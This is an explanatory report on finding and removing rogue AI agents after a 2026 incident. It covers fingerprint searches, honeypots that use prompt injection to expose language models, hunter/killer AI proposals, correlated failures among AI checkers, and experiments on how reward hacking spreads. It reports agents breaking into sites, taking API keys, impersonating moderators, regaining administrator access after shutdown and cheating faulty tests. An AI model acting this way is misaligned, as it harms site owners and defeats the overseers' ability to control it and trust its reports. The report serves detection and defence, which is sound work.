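In this kind of search, a fingerprint is a feature so distinctive that two pages sharing it probably have the same author. The agents on DseWiki left many fingerprints. One page was titled "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", which joins the name of a public data service to a question about cashiers with master's degrees. A person is very unlikely to invent the same title independently.

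Jonas Wiedermann-Möller's agent searched for these fingerprints. "This could be like one island," he told Axios, and he wanted to find others. He belongs to the volunteers' Discord group, Swarmchasers, which says it has traced likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups, many of which used similar methods. Some matched long strings of data from DseWiki to identical strings posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for people apparently working on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

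A single fingerprint can mislead when a search covers enough pages. If a phrase appears by coincidence on one page in a million, a search of 10 billion pages would return 10,000 innocent ones. Requiring a second, independent feature that is just as rare reduces the expected number to 0.01. But features are often not independent. For example, a student writing about cancer in Iowa might use several of the agents' phrases. Since 4 September, news articles and copies of the researchers' data have also contained the agents' exact words, so a match now means little unless the page has a reliable date.

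The investigators' totals differed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found messages on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to agreed there were more than 10. Most had identified the same core of wikis, sites for storing text, and link shorteners run by two universities.

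Many of the finds are small. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. On text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question. The lists also include the personal pages of two Polish technology workers and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. None of the owners of these other sites replied to Reuters, so the evidence of agent activity there is mostly matching text.

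AI seems to have been most useful at this stage. An agent can search for thousands of odd phrases, a task that would bore a person, though a person can search for a single phrase just as well. Publishing the data made this possible, since Wiedermann-Möller needed the researchers' examples to tell his agent what to look for. Willison turned the same data into a database that people can explore by asking an AI questions. But publication also shows anyone running rogue agents which behaviors make those agents detectable.

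### Earlier traces in a public archive

Researchers can also use fingerprints to find past agent activity. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a security service that scans web addresses for its users. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. The earliest scan that they were fairly confident came from an agent was on 6 March 2026, about two months before any agent activity that others had reported.

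They linked the scans to the DseWiki agents by their targets, tactics and timing. Thousands of the scans used the same unusual technique, many targeted data from the sources that the DseWiki agents had sought, and the scanning collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. The three together are much harder to explain as coincidence than a shared target alone, which would be weak evidence because many people look up public statistics.

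Cable and colleagues also found bursts of similar requests from November 2025, for theme park figures and Thai government data. These requests were less sophisticated, and the team was less confident that the same agents had made them, so it graded its evidence instead of giving a single start date.

The records also showed agents trying to hack three public data providers while working on ordinary questions. Cable and colleagues linked two of the attempts to the DseWiki agents, including one against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They could not link the third, against a digital library at the University of New Mexico. They saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, though they could not see private scans made through the service. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged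 its involvement. The two accounts probably overlap, which would mean that the researchers had independently found part of the government intrusion using only public records.

### Whose agents they were

To confirm that an agent made a post and learn who was running it, an investigator needs evidence beyond the text, such as server records. A website's server usually records the time of each visit and the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. These records are sometimes public. For example, a statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single campus news link tens of thousands of times, which no human reader would do.

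The evidence that the agents on DseWiki were OpenAI's was inconclusive. The agents said they were OpenAI's, but they also impersonated the wiki's moderators, so their claims are weak evidence. Some investigators traced activity to addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too. Some of the agents' connections came from other cloud companies or through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address.

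The timing of the visits was stronger evidence. On 21 June, the wiki received its first visits from addresses that the researchers associated with OpenAI. The next day the agents, which had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped posting, except on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably intervened.

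OpenAI then confirmed that the agents on DseWiki were its own. A week after the discovery, it had acknowledged only that German wiki, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Outsiders can show that two sites probably had the same visitors, but they usually need the operator's help to prove who those visitors were, and a criminal operator would not give it.

### Decoys that expose a language model

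With a honeypot, the designer doesn't have to guess where agents go, because the agents come to it. Most visitors will be people or simple scripts, though, so the designer needs a way to identify the language models.

One test uses prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI reads and obeys as an instruction. When an intruder types a command, the decoy's reply includes an instruction to enter some meaningless word. A script ignores it and a person would probably find it suspicious, but a language model may comply. A second test times the intruder's answer to an unexpected question in plain English. A script can't answer it, and a person needs a while to read it and type a reply, so a sensible answer within a second or two suggests a language model.

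Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research combined these tests in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). Over about three months, their decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, among which they identified eight potential AI agents, or about one in a million. Tests that wrongly flagged just one attempt in a million would have produced about eight false alarms. An intruder that passes both tests is less likely to be a false alarm, but some or all of the eight could still be.

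The tests could also miss agents. If they caught only one in ten, the true number would have been about 80, which is still only one attempt in 100,000. The tests probably miss a larger share of agents now, because developers train newer models to ignore planted instructions. But AI hacking tools are also much more common now, so the old count is a poor estimate of how many agents would visit the same decoy today.

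The 2026 decoys that posed as unprotected AI models didn't need such tests, because the attackers sent them the text that reveals an agent's purpose. But these decoys can catch only agents that use strangers' models.

Decoy passwords might catch a wider range of agents. DeGraff found that agents had been collecting exposed API keys, the passcodes that let programs use an online service, and had used some to get public crime statistics from an FBI website. A defender could leave a fake key in a similar place that would give no access but would alert the defender as soon as someone tried it. Human thieves collect exposed keys too, so the defender would still have to find out whether a person or an agent had taken it.

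### Timing, money and identification

An agent built on a language model tends to act in bursts, pausing while the model works out what to do next. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security research group Cisco Talos, lists this rhythm among the habits that may carry over from OpenAI's agents to AI tools built for attack. Other such habits are saving results in lasting storage and agents naming themselves to divide up the work. These names can show an investigator how many parts the work had and which agent was doing each.

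These signs reveal an agent, but not whether it has permission. A student's AI research assistant, a shop's price checker and a rogue agent may all pause between bursts of activity. As more people use agents for ordinary work, the signs will flag more and more agents that aren't rogue.

Identifiers for legitimate agents are meant to make rogue agents easier to distinguish. A company could give its agents a cryptographic key and have them sign every request to a website. The website could check the signature against a public list of keys and learn which company was responsible, without learning which customer the agent was working for. It could then treat unsigned automated visitors with more suspicion.

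Signing requests would help more with careless developers than with criminals. If the agents on DseWiki had signed their requests as OpenAI's, the moderator who began deleting their pages on 2 June could have written to OpenAI that day, and the researchers would not have had to infer the owner from IP addresses three months later. But someone running an open-weight model can use a stolen key, or leave the signature off and have the agent pass as a human visitor. A signature also shows only who sent an agent, so a signed agent could still be overstepping its permission.

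An agent that supports itself has to receive payments and run on somebody's hardware, and both leave records that are harder to avoid. A bank might notice an account that receives many small payments from strangers and spends nearly everything on servers. A cloud company might notice a customer who gave a false identity and runs expensive chips day and night without any visible product. Either pattern could also belong to a small company with a new product, so each is weak evidence on its own.

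The bank's and the cloud company's records would be more convincing together, but neither company can usually see the other's. Police can request both with legal authority if something has already made them suspicious. A search of public websites could raise that suspicion, and the records could then confirm or dispel it.

### How long an agent could stay hidden

A rogue agent has to take many actions to keep operating, and each one could expose it. Suppose each action independently has a 1% chance of leaving a trace that somebody notices. The agent's chance of staying unnoticed through *n* actions is then 0.99^*n*, which falls to about half after 69 actions and about 5% after 300. An agent taking one action a minute would reach 300 in five hours.

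| Chance of a noticed trace per action | Unnoticed after 100 actions | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 1%, which DseWiki suggests can be far too high. Agents made about 18,000 posts there, mostly in May and June, and no outsider publicly identified them until September. If each post had carried an independent 1% chance of giving them away, the chance that none did would have been less than one in 10^78. For that chance to be 50%, each post's chance of giving them away would have to be about one in 26,000.

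The moderator noticed the pages within ten days but cleaned them up like spam, without recognising them as the work of AI agents. Such recognition seems to have been very unlikely until people started looking for AI agents, and much more likely afterwards. Wiedermann-Möller began sharing new sites within hours of the first report.

The calculation also assumes that people notice each trace either immediately or never. On the internet, many traces remain, and every new fingerprint gives searchers another chance to find old traces, as when Cable and colleagues discovered in September scans that had taken place in March. This helps the defender, though a discovery six months late may come after the harm.

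The assumption that every agent runs the same risk may be the most misleading. Suppose half of all agents are careless and have a 2% chance of exposure per action, while the other half are careful and have none. The average risk is still 1% per action. After 300 actions, nearly all the careless agents have been exposed but none of the careful ones have, so about 50% of agents remain hidden. If every agent had a 1% risk, only about 5% would. A defender who studied only the exposed agents would conclude that agents are easy to catch.

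The discoveries of 2026 may have this bias. The agents on DseWiki used long, repetitive names and wrote to each other on pages that anyone could read. Some made backup pages in case the moderator deleted the originals, but they seem to have been trying to preserve their messages more than to hide who wrote them. Fetterman says the activity was fully traceable through public records because the agents had to improvise with public services. Attackers who build their own infrastructure leave fewer such traces. Even for OpenAI's agents, "fully" is too strong, since some pages are gone and Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

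Searchers could estimate some of what they are missing by comparing independent searches. If Yoon's list of 18 sites and Von Arx's list of 23 had 15 sites in common, the usual estimate of the total would be 18 × 23 / 15, or about 28. If they shared only six, it would be 69. But the method assumes that every site is equally easy to find. Both groups could start from the same published fingerprints, so they would tend to find the same easy sites, and the estimate would be too low. It also could not count agents that left no such fingerprints.

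### What only the company can see

The researchers who found DseWiki could read what the agents wrote there, but not the reasoning that OpenAI's systems recorded before each post. They could probably have learned much more from that reasoning about why the agents broke their rules. They were also unsure whether the agents' tasks were part of training or testing.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research saw OpenAI's records during six days at the company. Redwood explains that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and that earlier incidents from training were out of scope. The final reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August did not explicitly mention the wiki. At about the same time, people with no access to OpenAI's records were finding it on the public internet.

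On 5 September, 11 weeks after the first visit to the wiki from an address related to the company, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. In its statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*, the company said it had considered the wiki an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already shared. It added that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework within weeks. It also disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

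Accounts differ on whether OpenAI was unsure what to report or reluctant to report it. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. In either case, OpenAI chose what outsiders could examine. In a letter of 9 September to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, the American senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

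The owners of the affected sites learned late as well. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company. He told Reuters that the email fell "considerably short" of what he expected. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, heard from OpenAI around the time the story appeared.

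In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that companies should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such events. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident renewed scrutiny of how candid AI companies are about their models' failures. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

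Agents constantly do unintended things, so if companies had a broad duty to report them all, important cases could be lost among thousands of trivial ones. A full account of how agents got past a safeguard could also help others do the same. Neither risk is a reason against promptly telling an affected site's owner, or publishing the names and phrases by which others could recognise the agents. If OpenAI had done both in June, site owners could have checked their own records two months before the volunteers began to.

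### The privacy of everyone else

People who search for agents inevitably collect information about humans too. The DseWiki researchers tried to remove all personal details before publishing their data, and they left out human contributions except for moderators' deletions of agents' posts. They also warned readers that the wiki publicly records every visitor's IP address, which had let the researchers see when OpenAI's staff visited.

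Agents can expose people's information too. While making their requests, the agents wrote one user's access key into Vanderbilt's public log. Anyone who republished that log as evidence would have exposed the key again.

Finding more careful agents would probably require searching beyond public pages, in server logs, payment records or private messages, most of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Websites that delete their logs quickly protect those people, but they also destroy records that could confirm an agent's visit. A reasonable compromise is for each site to search its own logs for published fingerprints and share only the matches, so that nobody has to collect everyone's records. Someone must still check the matches before making an accusation, because they could easily include a person whose username and interests resemble an agent's.

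## Removing a rogue agent once it is found

Once a rogue agent is found, someone who controls the machine it runs on, or the accounts and websites it uses, has to stop it. They can often use methods that predate AI agents, but each method works on only some agents.

### Switching off, locking out and cleaning up

A developer can stop any agent that runs on its own machines, but it has to decide to do so. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June 2026, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI took offline the server that agents had been using as a message board and revoked their passwords. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents began building a new message board out of folder names, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face.

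Stopping agents also doesn't remove what they have made. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories agents had used for messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down the whole family of models behind the attack, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The removal took ten days even though it was on OpenAI's own computers and the agents were apparently trying to pass tests rather than to survive. A developer can't switch off a copy of its model on somebody else's computer.

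If a rogue agent rents machines from a cloud company, the company can close the agent's account. The agent loses those machines, but it could rent others if it has money and another false identity. Closing accounts doesn't affect an agent running on a criminal's own computers, and an agent on hijacked computers may have no account to close.

A website's owner can delete an agent's posts, but the agent keeps running elsewhere. Willison records that most of the agents' posts on DseWiki came after the moderator's first clean-up, and that one agent told the others which backup page to try if a page vanished.

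Owners can also lock agents out by changing stolen passwords and repairing known flaws. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems. Jack Cable, who investigated several of the intrusions, called them "quite rudimentary" and thought defenders already knew how to prevent most of them. Known defences would have helped less against the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, which found previously unknown flaws.

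A court can authorise the police to remove harmful software that criminals have put on other people's computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes such an operation in November 2026. Investigators removed the Gootloader program from over 100 servers and seized the web addresses that criminals used to control it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, but it depended on far fewer servers to spread and receive commands.

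Rogue agents might have no such centre. The closest precedent is Sality, a network of infected computers that passed messages directly to one another. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) explains how the security company CrowdStrike broke up the network in August 2026. Each computer kept a list of others that relayed messages, and CrowdStrike put false entries into these lists until more than 15,000 computers lost contact with the operator. The harmful software stayed on the computers, so a non-profit group began tracing their owners.

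Disconnecting Sality's computers worked because the computers needed the operator's orders to do anything new. Disconnection might also stop an agent that borrows strangers' models, since the agent can't work without them. But an agent that carries its own model could keep working after it lost contact with the other copies.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers what to do if ordinary means are not enough. He imagines an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human help and is about to cause a catastrophe, a scenario far beyond anything that happened in 2026. He looks only at measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Where defenders can identify particular targets, he thinks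 they would probably do better with a more limited measure, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

Two of his options use AI. Digital vermin, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, are programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as they can and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. In the growth calculation, vermin that took half of each machine's power would double the cost of running a copy of the rogue AI from $1,000 to $2,000 a month. That is more than the $1,500 each copy earned, so the number of copies would shrink even if defenders removed none. But the computers' owners would also lose half their processing power.

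Vermin would have to rewrite themselves to enter new kinds of computer and to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would contain an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without one, defenders could defeat the rogue AI and still have a worldwide infestation they couldn't stop.

Hunter/killer AI would instead search for the rogue AI on the computers it had reached and delete it. Vermeer gives three requirements:

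- It must be able to break into computers and keep running there.
- It must be strong enough to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power.
- It must stay under human control, or reliably act as people intend.

Vermeer assumes that defenders could build an AI with the necessary hacking skills, because the rogue AI would presumably have them already. He is less sure that a hunter could be both strong enough to win and safe enough to control. The rogue AI could escape while the hunter waited for permission to make each move, but if the hunter could choose its own targets and copy itself freely, the people who launched it might be unable to stop it. Another AI could monitor the hunter, but Vermeer thinks this might restrict it too much.

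The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence that this dilemma is real. OpenAI lists its agents' persistence over long tasks and their messages to one another among the causes of the attack. A team of hunters would probably also need to persist over long tasks and communicate.

Restrictions also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own computers. Hugging Face gave up no control over its AI by switching, because the filters had restricted what the models would discuss, not how independently they could act. The case shows only that badly designed restrictions can hinder a defender.

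### Whether more computing power would be enough

Vermeer suggests that a hunter could make up for its restrictions with more computing power. Its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer acknowledges that this works only if more computing power makes a hunter more capable. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater also argue that even an AI far cleverer than people would face the limits of computation.

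Defenders can outspend a small population of agents. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI millions* (2026) reported that by early August OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours to investigate the break-in, equivalent to running more than 7,000 GPUs continuously since the alarm on 19 July. Experts estimated the cost at $4 million to $15 million. Even $4 million would run 4,000 copies of a rogue agent for a month, at the $1,000 per copy per month assumed in the growth calculation.

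But OpenAI was investigating an attack by agents on its own machines. A hunter also needs a way into machines that belong to other people. If it can enter only 60% of the computers where copies are running, it can't remove more than 60% of the copies, however many data centres it has. That would be enough to shrink a population that rents its hardware, but not one that runs on hijacked models, which would require removing more than 93% a month according to the growth calculation.

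Sality also suggests that greater resources don't guarantee quick removal. CrowdStrike estimated that the operator had stolen at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, enough to support one criminal with few expenses. Governments and companies had far more money, yet the network lasted at least 23 years. Probably few of them tried very hard to remove it, so Sality is weaker evidence about what an all-out effort could achieve.

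Extra computing power might be more useful for keeping a hunter under control. If a hunter had ten times as much as its opponent, and having other models check each step tripled the computing power that step needed, the hunter could still take more than three steps for each one its opponent took. Computing power can't speed up human approval, though. If a person needed five minutes to approve each deletion, 20 people would need about 42 hours to clear 10,000 computers, and the rogue AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

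The defender's advantage would also shrink against a rogue deployment inside an AI company, which would be using the company's own chips.

The options Vermeer describes that don't use AI look worse. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to hit a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Buildings might still shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

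The other alternative to AI tools is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. Cutting off the system that turns website names into numerical addresses would be easier than most methods, but an AI could use the numbers directly. A shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Since a hunter AI would need the internet to spread, Vermeer suggests sending it out before any shutdown. He thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than either alternative, though he calls them highly speculative.

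### A worm that repaired computers

People have already released programs that break into computers to repair them. In August 2003 the Blaster worm, a harmful program that spreads by itself, was entering Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already issued a patch for. Somebody then released a second worm, Welchia. It entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install the patch, according to *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003). Symantec warned that Welchia made computers unstable.

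Welchia also overloaded networks. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when too many computers in one organisation downloaded the patch at once, the traffic could bring down the whole network. For example, if 50,000 computers sharing a connection of 100 megabits a second all started downloading a one-megabyte patch together, they would fill the connection for more than an hour. Spread over a week, the same downloads would use less than 1% of its capacity. A network manager can schedule downloads this way, but Welchia's copies did not coordinate with one another.

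Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it that week. Nicholas Weaver (2003), at Berkeley, wrote to a security mailing list that the incident should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

The Navy's delay can also support the opposite view, because a more destructive worm could have entered through the same flaw. Supporters of repair worms argued that a well-designed one would install the patch, do no harm and delete itself. DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* describes a successor to Welchia that appeared within a year, could enter computers in more ways and also removed files left by another worm, MyDoom.

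An AI hunter could avoid some of Welchia's mistakes, for example by measuring the traffic it caused and slowing down. But it would face an opponent that fought back, which Welchia did not. It also might not know which programs were essential to a hospital or factory, so it could do serious damage even while removing the right target.

### Responding before the culprit is known

Before sending a hunter AI, a government would have to conclude that a rogue AI was responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four simulated crisis meetings that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Officials, former officials and analysts played the American president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario,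 they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

While the attacker was unknown, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
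| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess about who was responsible could therefore start a war, or waste the time people had left to contain the agents. Participants found some measures that made sense in any case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

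Once they knew about the agents, participants in all four meetings wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted a plan prepared before any crisis, including rules for fighting such an opponent.

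Two-hour meetings about an invented attack can suggest how much would depend on identifying the attacker, but they can't show which response would work. The exercise may understate how hard it is to identify the attacker, because it gave participants a definite answer after a week, and a real government might have to wait much longer.

### Who could let an AI into other people's computers

The simplest authority for removing a rogue agent from a computer is the owner's consent. People already let antivirus software delete files, and they could let an AI that hunts rogue agents do the same. A few cloud companies own much of the hardware that can run the largest models, so agreements with them could cover many of the machines a rogue agent would be likely to use. Relying on consent doesn't work when nobody can find the owner or when the owner launched the agent.

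A court can authorise entry without the owner's consent, as in the Gootloader case, where investigators were looking for a known program. Authorising a hunter that chose its own targets would be harder. The US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched, and a judge could not know where the hunter would go next. The judge might approve a method with strict limits, such as deleting only files that match a known copy of the agent. But the agent could then escape by changing its files, so a legal limit could weaken the hunter in the same way as a technical one.

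A government could also order owners to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes letting national regulators order emergency shutdowns of AI systems in any sector and control how computing power is allocated during a crisis. It recommends matching the response to the severity of the incident. Ordering an owner to switch off a machine requires less trust in AI than sending another AI into it to hunt the rogue agent, but it works only if the owner obeys.

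Any authority to enter a computer should probably allow disconnection more readily than deletion, because owners can reverse a mistaken disconnection and investigators keep the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff saved the files from an outside account that its agents had been using. The files included Hugging Face passwords, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack. A hunter that deleted everything it found would have destroyed that evidence.

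None of these powers normally extends abroad. In the Sality operation, authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized web addresses themselves. The operator, whom CrowdStrike believes to be in Russia, remains free. If an American hunter entered Chinese computers without permission, Chinese officials would have to work out who was attacking them and why, and might reasonably conclude it was the United States. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue agents. Both governments would need it working before anyone launched a hunter.

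## Whether the defending AI can be relied on

Governments are unlikely to let an AI search their computers, and people are unlikely to let one check what they read, unless they can rely on its judgement. Accuracy on ordinary cases isn't enough, because a defending AI's opponents resemble it, may influence it, and may be more capable than it is.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of manipulative messages, and a message gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent (a correlation of 0), knowing which messages one misses doesn't help predict which the other misses, and 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the manipulative messages get through. But similar models tend to make the same mistake on the same case, which is called correlated failure. If the correlation is 1, the two checkers miss exactly the same messages, so 10% get through.

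Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both checkers miss. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, that share is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second checker then catches 45% of what the first one missed, while an independent one would catch 90%.

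| Each checker misses | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5% |

Measured correlations between models' mistakes are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

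In forecasting, the overlap may be even greater. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend. A pair of checkers can still improve as their mistakes become more alike. If each checker's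 miss rate falls from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the proportion of cases that both miss falls from 8% to 2.6%.

Using models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the judgements were read another way. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it makes more sense to choose a pair by its measured joint errors than by its developers. A second check that doesn't use a language model, such as looking up the original document, probably adds more.

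The harm from shared mistakes also depends on what the hostile AI is doing. If a chatbot repeats a common error from the internet, a defender that learned from the same text may well repeat it too, but if the chatbot lies, a similar model is likely to represent the claim as false and can flag it. Similarity can even be useful in the search for rogue agents, and may have helped Kimi K3 guess what kind of website OpenAI's agents had used.

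An AI judge can also be too generous to models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues found that nine models, when marking other models' answers, gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

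### Cheating that spreads between agents

A defending AI may recognise misconduct and still join in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical, yet over 90% of those already on the message board joined the attack.

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

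Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some cheating began before there was anything to copy, and Vaid traced most of it to a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

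In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But this did not stop cheating from spreading, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The result is still somewhat reassuring for defenders, because the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. This suggests that a model that readily breaks a rule can still judge reliably whether others have broken it.

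Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning about an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% after the same warning about a cheat with no label.

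The results may not apply to a team of defending agents. Fourteen of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, so a teammate's cheat showed how to pass and also suggested that cheating was acceptable. The cheating carried over to new problems only some of the time. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of the others. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

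How often agents cheated depended heavily on the model. Among agents running on GPT-4.1, 9% cheated without an example to copy, but 86% did after seeing one accepted cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so here too the developer's name is a poor predictor of how a model will behave.

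A team that searches computers for rogue agents could cheat by reporting that a machine is clean without inspecting it, and an automatic check could accept the report. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. A supervisor could do this by planting a harmless decoy on some machines and rejecting any report on those machines that doesn't mention it.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

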